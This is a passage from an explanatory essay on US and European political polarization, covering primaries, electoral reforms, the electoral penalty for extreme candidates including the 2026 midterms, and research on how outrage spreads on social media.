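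They measured voting records with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group that scores members from 0 to 100. Among these narrow winners, Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans. If holding the seat affects only who wins next time, a narrow Democratic win should raise the district's later score by

*0.48 × 47.6 ≈ 22.8 points*

If politicians also adjust their positions to their chances of winning, the rise should be larger, because a Democrat defending the seat could vote more liberally and a Republican challenger would have to promise more moderate votes. The actual rise was 21.2 points, no larger than expected without adjustment. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button, 2018) reached the same result with newer methods and elections up to 2012.

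The 47.6-point difference is strong evidence against full convergence. Both sets of winners came from districts that had split almost evenly, where the median voter theorem predicts that candidates will take nearly identical positions.

*How Do Voters Matter?* reaches a different conclusion using the redrawing of districts in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. When a district gained Democratic voters, its representative voted further left, partly because a Democrat was more likely to win and partly because individual representatives responded to the new electorate. The two findings may be compatible, because holding a seat changes a party's chances of winning without changing what local people want, while new boundaries change who the voters are. A politician could ignore a shift in her chances and still respond to a shift in her voters' opinions. So it is too strong to say that voters merely choose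 between fixed positions, even if close general elections do little to moderate the winners.

### Safe seats

Many people blame polarization on safe seats, where a politician's main risk of losing is in her own party's primary. Such seats have become more common. Saunders reports that the number of House districts voting within five points of the national presidential result fell from 164 in 1998 to 40 in 2022. He cites a Cook Political Report analysis that attributes 58 per cent of the fall in competitive seats to geographical sorting of voters and 42 per cent to redistricting.

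McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *Does Gerrymandering Cause Polarization?*, found very little evidence that district boundaries were responsible for polarization in Congress. It came mainly from Democrats and Republicans representing the same districts differently. They also drew their own maps by computer and predicted how the resulting members would vote. As they explain in The Monkey Cage's *Don't Blame Gerrymandering for Polarization, Redux* (2012), the predicted polarization was only slightly lower than in the real Congress, even with maps that made districts as mixed and competitive as possible. These predictions assume that members would vote like existing members from similar districts, which might not hold if nearly every seat were competitive. But the Senate supports the same conclusion, because it polarized almost as fast as the House even though nobody can redraw state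 boundaries for advantage.

A closely fought district may also contain few moderates. McCarty and others studied districts that are moderate on average because they combine liberal and conservative areas, in research summarised by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2018). Candidates there have little reason to move to the centre, and can instead please donors, activists and primary voters. The underlying paper, *Geography, Uncertainty, and Polarization*, links this to uncertainty about the median voter, who could be well to the left one year and well to the right the next if turnout varies. As in the model of policy-minded parties, this uncertainty lets candidates stay apart even when the race is close.

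### Who decides to run

Voters can choose only among the people who run for office. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in his book *Who Wants to Run?* (2019) that the pool of House candidates has become more extreme. Running has become more burdensome and the job less attractive, which he thinks deters moderates most because they have less to gain from winning.

For example, suppose the other party's candidate will enact a policy at 8 on a policy scale unless somebody beats her. A person whose ideal is 2 would gain 6 units by replacing that policy with her own, while a person at 5 would gain only 3. If running is as unpleasant as losing 4 units of policy, only the person at 2 will run, even though voters might have preferred the person at 5.

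The evidence from Moskowitz and colleagues fits this account, since it shows extreme newcomers replacing moderates who had kept their views. But it does not show whether other moderates declined to run or ran and lost. If they declined to run, the parties could move apart even if voters consistently preferred moderates. Whether voters do prefer moderates is a separate question about the extremist penalty.

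### Changing who votes in the primary

Reformers have tried to reduce party voters' influence on candidates by opening primaries to everyone. Under California's top-two system, all candidates appear on one primary ballot and the two with the most votes go on to the general election, even if they belong to the same party. In a strongly Democratic district, two Democrats may face each other in November. Republicans there can help elect the more moderate one, so a candidate has a reason to appeal to them.

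McGhee and Shor's *Has the Top Two Primary Elected More Moderates?* found that adopting the top-two primary had an inconsistent effect on legislators' behaviour in California and Washington. Democrats in California's state legislature became more moderate, but according to Democracy Chronicles' *Top Two Election Systems*, members of Congress from the two states did not.

Grose (2020), in *Reducing Legislative Polarization*, found instead that members of Congress from states with top-two or open primaries had less extreme voting records than those from states with closed primaries. This is an association, and only California, Louisiana and Washington had a top-two system. Those states could differ from the others in ways that also affect how their politicians vote.

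California's before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. An article from the Hoover Institution reports Grose's earlier finding that the median member of each state chamber was more moderate in 2013 than in 2011. But the 2012 election also used new districts, drawn by an independent commission. Sixteen new Assembly members came from districts where the incumbent had lost or not run again, so the reforms may have worked partly by changing who ran.

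Other research suggests why the effect might be small. Kousser, Phillips and Shor found little evidence that California's candidates presented themselves differently under the new rules. Ahler, Citrin and Lenz found that voters did not know enough about the candidates to pick out the moderates, which would keep a wider electorate from rewarding moderation.

Alaska went further with a measure voters approved in 2020. Its open primary sends four candidates to the general election, where voters rank them. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, repeating this until someone wins. The Alaska Current (2024) credits the system with the bipartisan majorities in both chambers of the state legislature.

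The system also let Lisa Murkowski, a centrist Republican senator who had voted to convict Donald Trump in his 2021 impeachment trial, avoid a party primary in 2022. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator from Louisiana who also voted to convict, lost a primary in spring 2026, and Saunders attributes his defeat to that vote. The contrast suggests that primary rules can decide whether an individual moderate stays in office, but it does not show how much the rules matter in general, because the two senators faced different voters in different years.

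Ranked ballots do not guarantee a moderate winner either. Suppose three candidates stand at 2, 5 and 8 on a left-right scale and receive 38, 24 and 38 first choices. Everyone at the two ends ranks the centrist second, so she would beat either rival in a two-way race. But she is eliminated first because she has the fewest first choices. Alaska is only one state and has held a handful of elections under its system so far, which is too little evidence to estimate an average effect on polarization.

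### When European parties face radical rivals

In most of Western Europe, proportional representation lets a radical party win seats without first taking over a larger party. Its success can then change its competitors' positions. Abou-Chadi and Krause (2018) tested this in *The Causal Effect of Radical Right Success on Mainstream Parties' Policy Positions*, using a regression discontinuity design like the one researchers use for close primaries. They found that mainstream parties moved towards anti-immigrant positions when radical right parties succeeded, and that changes in public opinion did not fully account for the shift.

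Parties in these countries change position in response to competition, which Lee and colleagues did not find House members doing. A European party can rewrite its programme and expect its legislators to vote for it, while an individual American candidate may find it harder to convince voters that she has changed.

Moving towards a radical rival doesn't seem to win a mainstream party any of the rival's supporters, though by Hotelling's reasoning it should. *Does accommodation work?* (Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, 2022) studied Western European elections from 1976 to 2017 and found no evidence that moving towards the radical right reduced the radical right's support. According to Good Authority's *Embracing populism doesn't hurt right-wing parties*, the researchers compared 350 mainstream party strategies across 108 elections with the radical right's share of the vote, then looked at whether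 individual voters switched parties. Cohen told the University of Mannheim that established parties may keep trying because "they simply do not know what else to do."

This may be because the move draws attention to the radical party's favourite subject. People are more likely to call immigration their country's most important problem when mainstream parties take positions closer to the radical right's. Voters may also doubt that the mainstream party is sincere. The study gives little support to the idea that mainstream parties can win back voters from radical parties by copying those parties' policies, though it does not rule out that they gain voters from other parties.

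### Competition for control of Congress

American parties also compete nationally for control of each chamber, and this may divide them more than the contest for votes in any one district. In an argument Saunders summarises, the political scientist Frances Lee points out that either party has had a realistic chance of winning Congress in most elections since 1980. The minority therefore has a reason to keep the majority from succeeding, even on bills that some minority members do not mind. Members in safe seats can join in at little risk.

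Party leaders help turn this incentive into votes in Congress. Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, used a statistical model to separate members' own preferences from pressure by their leaders. They estimate that party discipline accounted for about 65 per cent of the polarization in roll-call voting in 2018, and that leaders' influence has grown, particularly since the 1970s. The estimate depends on the model, but it implies that members' preferences are much closer together than their votes.

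If Frances Lee is right, competition explains a substantial part of the gap in voting records, though it need not have made anyone's views more extreme. There is much less reason to think candidates moved apart to win votes in general elections. Southern realignment, the sorting of voters into parties and the replacement of moderates explain more of the change in who sits in Congress. None of the studies gives a percentage for vote competition alone, but it probably contributed little directly to more extreme positions. It more clearly failed to pull the parties back together, even in districts decided by a few votes.

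## Do voters punish or reward extreme candidates?

In US House elections, extreme candidates have done slightly better than moderates in primaries and worse in general elections. *Candidate Ideology and Electoral Success* (Hall and Snyder, 2015) found this pattern by estimating the positions of more than 5,000 candidates who ran between 1980 and 2010. Hall and Snyder focused on open seats, where no incumbent is running, because primary challenges to sitting members are rare and most members first enter the House through an open seat.

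Hall and Snyder estimated each candidate's position from her donors. A donor's score is the average NOMINATE score of the incumbents he gave money to, weighted by the size of his gifts, and a candidate's score is the weighted average of her donors' scores. A candidate who gets most of her money from groups that fund conservative incumbents counts as conservative. Some interest groups may give to likely winners in both parties, which would make those winners look moderate, so Hall and Snyder used only donations from the primary season and repeated the analysis without donations to incumbents. The scores are still rough within a party. Among winners of open seats, they correlate with later voting records at between 0.45 and 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

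### Small rewards in primaries, penalties in November

Hall and Snyder measured how far each candidate in a primary stood from the most extreme one, adjusting for the number of candidates and each candidate's share of the money raised. A candidate who was more moderate by one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between a candidate and the average) won about 1 percentage point less of the vote and was 2.5 to 6 points less likely to win. The 2.5-to-6-point range comes from four versions of the scores, with samples of 903 to 1,210 candidates. The reward for extremity was larger among Republicans than among Democrats.

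Even this small reward is probably an overestimate, because candidates with very few donations have no score, and Hall and Snyder suspect that many of them are fringe figures who lose badly. They also found that extremists did no better in primaries with low turnout, which counts against the popular idea that extremists win primaries because only the most committed people vote. The 2026 Democratic primaries do not suggest a much larger reward either. In July, Brookings' *Democratic insurgents are winning on economics not culture* (2026) described the record of leftists against centrists as muddled, with moderates winning several key contests.

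Hall and Snyder used a different method for general elections because they did not know where each district's median voter stood on their scale. They looked at the midpoint between the two candidates. If a Democrat at 3 faces a Republican at 7, the midpoint is 5, and voters below it are nearer to the Democrat. If both candidates move left by 1, the midpoint falls to 4 and the Democrat loses everyone between 4 and 5, wherever the median is. So if voters choose the nearer candidate, Democrats should do better as the midpoint moves right.

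With the district's presidential vote and the distance between the candidates held constant, a shift of one standard deviation to the right was associated with a Democratic vote share 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points higher. Democrats' chance of winning was 5.9 to 12.6 percentage points higher. These estimates came from smaller samples of 253 to 337 races.

Hall and Snyder conclude that the penalty extreme candidates face in November is much larger than the reward they get in the primary. The two sets of figures are hard to compare directly, because a candidate who moves alone shifts the midpoint only half as far as she moves. A simpler check is to compare everyone who won a seat with everyone who lost at either stage. The winners were clearly more moderate on two of the four scores and barely differed from the losers on the other two, so extremists had no overall advantage on any of them.

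Hall and Snyder do not claim that candidates' positions caused these results. Moderates might also seem more competent, or get more endorsements from newspapers and local politicians.

### Close primaries and a fading penalty

Close primaries give a better idea of how much a party loses by nominating an extremist, and an early estimate was very large. *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (Hall, 2015) used close primaries to study House races from 1980 to 2010. Nominating the extremist lowered the party's vote share by 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

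Later work by Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall found a much smaller penalty in state legislative elections from 2000 to 2022. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) summarises the results. After close primaries, the extremist's penalty was between 2 and 5 points, depending on the measure of extremity. This may differ from Hall's figure because of the office, the period or the candidates, and perhaps partly by chance, since close House primaries are scarce.

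Across all contested state legislative races, a candidate one standard deviation more moderate gained 1.56 points. Replacing the most extreme Democrat with the most moderate would gain 12 points, but hardly any party has that choice. Moderates' advantage halved between 2000 and 2020, while extremists' advantage in primaries did not decline.

An extreme candidate risks less in a safe district. A penalty of 3 points loses the seat where her party normally gets 51 per cent of the vote, but where it gets 60 per cent she still wins with 57 and only has to worry about the primary. As the penalty shrinks and competitive districts become rarer, there are fewer places where nominating an extreme candidate would lose the party the seat.

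The benefit of moderation has declined similarly in House elections. According to Good Authority, Canes-Wrone and Kistner studied these elections from 1980 to 2016 and found that moderation helped overall, but that by 2010–16 its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline came from challengers, while incumbents continued to benefit from moderation throughout. They point out that voters know more about incumbents. Cuts in local news coverage may also have made it harder to learn anything about a challenger beyond her party.

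Experiments support the idea that lack of information matters. *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?* (Coppock, Blyth and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 243 studies in which 434,079 people chose between hypothetical candidates whose attributes researchers had varied. In the American studies, partisans typically preferred a candidate from the other party who shared their policy views to one from their own party who did not. So people respond to candidates' positions when told about them. But a voter who wants a candidate to share her views will prefer a moderate only if she is fairly moderate herself.

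### Turnout can favour extremists

Cutler, Hassell and Reuning analysed surveys of more than 250,000 people from 2010 to 2022, in which respondents placed House candidates on an ideological scale. Good Authority reports that people were more likely to turn out and vote for their own party's candidate if they saw that candidate as more extreme. They were also more likely to do so if they saw the opposing candidate as extreme, though this effect was smaller. Independents, too, were more likely to vote for candidates they saw as extreme.

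The theory of abstention from alienation predicts something like the first result, since people far from the centre may stay at home if no candidate's views are close to theirs. The overall effect for a party depends on the district, and is most favourable where the party was already likely to win. Suppose an extreme Republican raises turnout by 3 points among Republicans and by 2 among Democrats. In a district with 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, she gains 1.8 votes and her opponent gains 0.8. In a district with 30 Republicans and 70 Democrats, she gains 0.9 and her opponent gains 1.4.

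Despite their many respondents, these surveys are limited evidence about whether perceived extremity affects turnout. People who follow politics closely are more likely to vote and may also be more likely to see candidates as strongly ideological, which alone could produce a link between the two. Still, the results seriously challenge the assumption that an extremist must lose votes among everyone except her most committed supporters.

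### Why Bonica and Split Ticket disagree

Analysts disagree most sharply over whether moderation helps candidates at all. The political scientist Adam Bonica concluded in one study that it generally has little to do with winning and that parties should appeal to their base first. *Are Moderates More Electable?*, a reply to Bonica from the election-analysis site Split Ticket, finds that moderates did better in every election cycle from 2018 to 2024.

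Split Ticket measures candidates' wins above replacement, a term from baseball for what is here the difference between a candidate's actual result and the result a statistical model predicts for an ordinary candidate of the same party. Lakshya Jain, who co-founded the site, writes in *Full Wins Above Replacement (WAR) Database* (2025) that the model accounts for demographics, incumbency, partisanship and campaign finance.

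Jain then compared incumbents by caucus. In 2018, members of the Blue Dogs, the most moderate Democratic group, did 4.8 points better than expected and 5 points better than members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Among Republicans, members of the establishment Main Street Partnership beat expectations by 2.7 points and did almost 4 points better than members of the hard-line Freedom Caucus. The order within each party was the same in the next three elections, although by 2024 the Main Street Republicans were no longer beating expectations.

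Jain acknowledges that Split Ticket would have found almost no link between moderation and performance among Democrats if it had used NOMINATE scores instead of caucus membership. He blames the scores, which rank the left-wing Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more moderate than Hakeem Jeffries, her party's leader in the House. NOMINATE scores members by how they voted, regardless of their reasons. If a left-wing Democrat opposes a compromise as too weak, she votes with the Republicans who oppose it as too strong, and the algorithm places her closer to them. Among Republicans, moderation and performance are clearly linked even on these scores.

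Jain is right that a scale that puts Ocasio-Cortez in the middle of her party is a poor test of whether moderates win. But his use of incumbents biases the comparison in the other direction. Suppose an ordinary Democrat would get 47 per cent in one district and 65 per cent in another. A Democrat has to do at least 3 points better than that to hold the first seat, but can do 10 points worse and still hold the second comfortably. Moderate Democrats tend to represent districts like the first, so a comparison of incumbents would favour them even if their positions won them no votes.

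Jain accepts that his comparison does not establish cause, and suggests that strongly ideological groups may choose candidates with poor political instincts. Morris (2026), in *Democrats' Moneyball metric is a swing and a miss*, argues that the measure, wins above replacement, describes the last election but cannot reliably predict how the same candidate will do in the next. If so, much of the score must come from luck or circumstance rather than from anything lasting about the candidate, including her position.

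### Comparisons on the same ballot

Some researchers compare candidates who face the same voters on the same day, which avoids the need to build a baseline. A precinct's voters may choose a governor, a senator and a House member on one ballot. If one of a party's candidates gets 48 per cent in that precinct and another gets 51, differences in turnout cannot explain the gap.

*The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* applies this method to precinct results from 2016 to 2022. A shift of one standard deviation in the midpoint between the candidates lowered vote share by an average of 0.6 points, less than half the effect Hall and Snyder found for earlier House elections. The size of the effect varied with the office, incumbency and how much information voters had.

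The study concludes that turnout probably matters more than persuasion, but its design cannot test that. If an extreme candidate for governor brings angry opponents to the polls, they will vote against the rest of her party too. Comparing her with her party's other candidates on the ballot cannot detect this effect, because they all lose votes.

*Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2024) also compares candidates on the same ballot. It covers Republicans who publicly denied the result of the 2020 presidential election and ran for governor, senator, secretary of state or attorney general in 2022. Its preferred estimate, based on 68 Republican candidates in 20 states, is that deniers did 3.2 points worse than other Republicans in the same state, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 5.5. In 20 statewide races that year, the winner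 got less than 53 per cent of the two-party vote, so a penalty of this size could change who wins.

Among 393 House candidates, Malzahn and Hall found no difference. They suggest that a denier in a strongly Republican district alienates fewer of her voters, and that voters may care more about the issue in statewide races because statewide officials have more power over elections. In primaries for state offices, deniers did about 2 points better than their opponents, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or negative.

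Denying an election result is an unusual kind of extremity because it reveals little about a candidate's positions on taxes or immigration. The deniers may also have been less experienced or more conservative than other Republicans. Comparing Republicans with each other also misses any votes the whole party lost because some of its candidates were deniers.

### Donors

Donors seem to penalise extremists less than general-election voters do. In *Giving to the Extreme?* (2024), Meisels, Clinton and Huber described hypothetical House candidates to about 7,000 people who had donated in a midterm election. Donors penalised candidates who were more moderate than themselves about five times as heavily as those who were more extreme. But donors also cared about winning. How competitive the district was and how extreme the opponent was mattered as much as how well the candidate's ideology matched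 their own.

Hall and Snyder adjust for money, as does Split Ticket, so their estimates compare an extremist with a moderate who has the same funds. If the extremist's position helps her raise more, her real disadvantage is smaller than they report. Malzahn and Hall left campaign spending out of their model because a candidate's position might affect how much she has to spend.

### The 2026 midterms

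The November 2026 midterms restarted the argument over whether voters punish or reward extreme candidates. Democrats gained 41 House seats, eight Senate seats and five governorships, according to People's Policy Project's *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (2026). Because Democrats of every kind won, the party's factions have had to argue about margins. A candidate who goes from 50–50 to 52–48 gains 2 points of vote share and 4 points of margin, so a gain looks twice as large when measured by margin.

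Third Way, which campaigns for centre-left policies, published *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities* the day after the election. It covers the seven moderates who flipped six Senate seats and held Georgia. On average, they beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margin in their states by 21 points and ran 5 points ahead of their party's statewide House vote. Three candidates further to the left, in Michigan, Minnesota and Maine, ran an average of 5 points behind the House vote, and each did worse than the Democratic candidate for governor in the same state.

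The comparison with governors is useful because it keeps the state and the year fixed. The comparison with the seven senators is less fair because Third Way chose moderates who had won in states that Donald Trump carried, which leaves out any moderate who ran in such a state and lost.

*I Don't Think Moderates Meaningfully Outperformed Progressives in 2026* (Longman, 2026) quotes figures from the political scientist Alan Abramowitz, who used a more systematic comparison and reached a similar conclusion. After adjusting for incumbency and each state's presidential vote, Abramowitz found that progressive Senate candidates' margins were more than 9 points worse than expected, while moderates' margins were more than 6 points better. Every progressive did worse than expected, and every moderate did better.

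A gap of 15 points of margin, or about 7.5 of vote share, is far larger than most earlier studies would suggest, and it comes from only six progressives and seven moderates. Longman accepts that the result probably means something, but names several other differences between the two groups. Five of the six progressives ran in states with Democratic governors, some of them unpopular, while five of the seven moderates ran in states with Republican governors. In Maine, Troy Jackson was a late replacement for a candidate whose campaign had collapsed, and he faced Susan Collins, a 30-year incumbent. In Texas, James Talarico, a moderate, faced the scandal-plagued Ken Paxton. With only 13 candidates, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of ideology.

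The left-wing policy analyst Matt Bruenig objects to the baselines in many post-election charts, which add the same national swing to every state. One chart he criticises took Harris's share in each of 12 states, added 7.5 points, and treated the result as what an ordinary Democrat would have received. Bruenig points out that going from 80 to 90 per cent means persuading half of the remaining voters, while going from 20 to 30 means persuading only an eighth of them. He thinks it makes more sense to expect an ordinary candidate to persuade the same proportion of the remaining voters in every state.

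The choice of measure can change which candidate appears to have done better. Suppose a moderate gets 53 per cent in a state where Harris got 45, and a progressive gets 62 per cent where Harris got 55. The progressive has the higher vote share, but the moderate ran further ahead of Harris, by 8 points compared with 7.

| | Result | Expected if every state swings 7.5 points | Expected if 15 per cent of other voters switch |
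|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, Harris 45 | 53 | 52.5 (beat it by 0.5) | 53.25 (missed it by 0.25) |
| Progressive, Harris 55 | 62 | 62.5 (missed it by 0.5) | 61.75 (beat it by 0.25) |

A uniform swing therefore overstates moderates' performance if they run in more Republican states. In this example, though, changing the baseline shifts the comparison by only 1.5 points of vote share, which would remove about a fifth of Abramowitz's gap. Abramowitz also adjusted for presidential partisanship, so this objection may apply less to him than to the simplest charts. Bruenig's other objection, that a Democrat's performance against any such baseline depends partly on the strength of her Republican opponent, is harder to answer.

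*Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), a version of Bruenig's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, puts the moderates' advantage at close to zero. His criticisms can't establish that. Flawed baselines make the size of the advantage uncertain, so it could still be a few points.

*What Kinds of Candidates Win Elections?* (Caley and Wertheimer, 2026) is the most careful test so far. It used language models to score how closely each campaign's website and advertisements resembled those of the caucuses in Congress, then compared candidates within the same precinct, adjusting for money and incumbency. Caley and Wertheimer say they would have preferred the opposite result. On election day, they published 51 predictions of which of two candidates would do better.

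Their follow-up, *2026 Election Recap I* (2026), reports that 35 of the 46 predictions they could check were right, compared with about 23 expected by chance. From 2020 to 2024, a typical moderate's margin was 4 or 5 points better than that of a typical candidate from the party's flank, but in 2026 this advantage shrank by almost half. The score measures how candidates present themselves, so it reflects both rhetoric and policy positions.

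Ideology explains little of the Democrats' victory. Political Wire's *Anatomy of a Landslide* (2026) quotes Abramowitz's estimate that an average Democrat running for an open Senate seat would have won by about 15 points in a state that split evenly in 2024. Bonica's *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* (2026) attributes the victory to turnout, saying that Democrats mobilised more of their voters than Republicans did for the first time in over a generation.

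Bonica also expects polarization in Congress to reach a new high, because Republican losses, retirements and a very conservative group of new members are moving the party to the right. If most of the Republicans who lost held competitive seats, they were probably among the party's more moderate members. Voters can therefore punish a party and leave its representatives more extreme.

### How large the penalty is, and where it applies

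The table shows the main estimates on one scale, with margins converted to vote share. The standard deviations come from different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Source | Elections | Comparison | Extremist's loss, in points of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Snyder | Open House seats, 1980–2010 | One standard deviation in the midpoint | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Handan-Nader and colleagues | State legislatures, 2000–2022 | One standard deviation in position | 1.56 |
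| Handan-Nader and colleagues | State legislatures, after close primaries | More extreme nominee against more moderate | 2 to 5 |
| *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* | Several offices, 2016–2022 | One standard deviation in the midpoint, turnout fixed | 0.6 |
| Malzahn and Hall | Statewide offices, 2022 | Election deniers against other Republicans | 3.2 |
| Malzahn and Hall | House, 2022 | Election deniers against other Republicans | 0 |
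| Caley and Wertheimer | Several offices, 2020–2024 | About three standard deviations in presentation | 2 to 2.5 |
| Caley and Wertheimer | Several offices, 2026 | About three standard deviations in presentation | A little over 1 |

American general elections still seem to favour moderates, by roughly half a point to 2 points of vote share for an ordinary difference in position between candidates. A party that nominates the more extreme of two serious contenders probably loses about 2 to 5 points. Hall's estimate of 9 to 13 points looks too high for current elections. Some of the loss may come from other qualities of the candidates, so the effect of position alone could be smaller.

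The penalty for extremity is larger in competitive races. In House races, it has declined less for incumbents, whose records voters know, than for challengers. It is small or absent in districts that one party dominates, where an extremist may gain from higher turnout. Primary voters reward extremity slightly, and donors appear to reward it more strongly. A candidate who needs votes from the other side therefore has a reason to moderate, but one in a safe seat can take an extreme position and lose very few votes.

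## Do hostile and extreme messages win more attention?

Posts that attack or blame opponents tend to get more shares, likes and news coverage than civil ones. Most of this evidence concerns hostile rhetoric, and few of the studies measure how far a message's policy position is from the centre, so it is much less clear whether extreme positions also win attention. A politician might gain attention through hostility while keeping moderate policies.

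### What people share

Language that is both moral and emotional spreads well on Twitter. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each such word raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 per cent, so a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get 12 with one of these words and about 14 with two. Words that were moral but not emotional made almost no difference.

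These words need not be hostile to spread. In tweets about same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words nearly doubled retweets, while negative ones cut them by 13 per cent. The mood on Twitter was celebratory at the time, with many people using the hashtag "#lovewins". On climate change, negative words raised retweets by 31 per cent and positive ones had no clear effect. The study is therefore better evidence that moral feeling spreads than that hostility does. On gun control and climate change, moral feeling also spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among others.

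Mentioning opponents seems to matter more for sharing than emotional language does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 10 per cent more shares, which supports the earlier finding, though the effect was about half as large. Each negative word was associated with 14 per cent more shares, and each word referring to the other side, such as "leftist" in a conservative's post or the name of a Democratic politician, with 67 per cent more. This last increase was 99 per cent for members of Congress and 41 per cent for news outlets. Words referring to the poster's own side had no clear effect.

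A post could count as out-group language just by naming an opponent, even if it didn't attack them. For example, one of the most widely shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. Trump was president for most of the period, so liberal outlets had good reason to write about him and readers had good reason to share the news. But Trump's presidency cannot be the whole explanation, because general labels such as "right-wing" had an even larger effect than politicians' names. Each out-group word also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions on Facebook.

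The figures are correlations, though, from platforms that were already ranking posts. If a ranking favours posts about opponents, more people see them, which accounts for some of the extra shares. Rathje and colleagues could not separate this effect from users' own tendency to share such posts.

### What people click

Headline tests avoid that problem. The news site Upworthy used to write several headlines for the same story, show them to visitors at random and keep whichever got the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, run between 2013 and 2015. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one negative word would raise clicks per 10,000 views from 139 to about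 142.

*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* used the same archive to test whether the target of negative language matters. Negativity about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for negativity about the reader's own group. A 14.1 per cent increase on Upworthy's average rate would give a total of about 159 clicks per 10,000 views. This is the best evidence that hostility towards opponents attracts readers in its own right, although the effect is much smaller than the correlations for sharing would suggest.

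Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words. An editor who writes a more negative headline may also make it more specific or more intriguing, and those changes may explain some of the extra clicks.

Readers do not click on everything they share. Robertson and colleagues found that moral words reduced clicks and that angry words had no clear effect on them. They suggest this is because clicking is private while sharing is public. Someone may share an outraged post to show her friends which side she is on, but have little interest in reading more posts like it. If so, how much an audience rewards outrage depends partly on whether other people can see its reactions.

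### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid hostile posts to test whether they keep people on a platform. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. The study defined toxic text as rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. An algorithm predicted what share of human judges would call each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything above 30 per cent, which was 7 per cent of what these users would have seen.

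People used the platforms slightly less, with an index of engagement falling by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent, and users saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform hides toxic posts, it may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors.

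The experiment had no comparison group with an equal number of harmless posts hidden, so part of the drop could have come from people having fewer posts to look at. A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people makes this less likely to be the main reason. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

Participants did not necessarily like the posts whose comments they opened. They found a post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version, but they found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again. Similarly, the Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues rated the political posts chosen by the engagement ranking lower than those in the chronological feed.

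Some people seem to want toxic posts whether or not a ranking algorithm promotes them. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts. Users saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts but shared a larger proportion of those they saw.

Still, a less hostile feed can keep its audience. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings, most of them designed to reduce polarization, on 9,386 people for six months. Averaged across the five, time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than 30 seconds a day, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes a study of Bluesky in which users with less toxic feeds continued to enjoy the platform.

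### Learning from likes

If outrage earns likes, people may learn to express more of it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software trained to recognise moral outrage to analyse 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, that user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

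Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether the feedback was the cause. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network. They then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to earn as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants came to choose them more often. Participants who had seen mostly outraged tweets also tended to pick one on their first turn, before they had received any likes.

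In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those at least as readily as others learned to post outrage. People can therefore learn to express either calm or outrage, whichever gets more likes. The researchers gave participants an incentive to seek likes, so the experiments show that people can adapt to an audience but not how much they try to in ordinary life.

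The way a feed ranks posts can also give people a false idea of what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional posts that favoured the participants' own political side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things and said they intended to post more of them. A ranking designed to favour posts that appeal to both sides reduced this material but made participants underestimate how common some of it was. The experiments measured intentions, which people may not act on.

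People may misjudge each other even without a ranking. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a tweet, and asked other people to guess from the text. The readers consistently guessed more outrage than the writers had reported.

### Have politicians learned to be rude?

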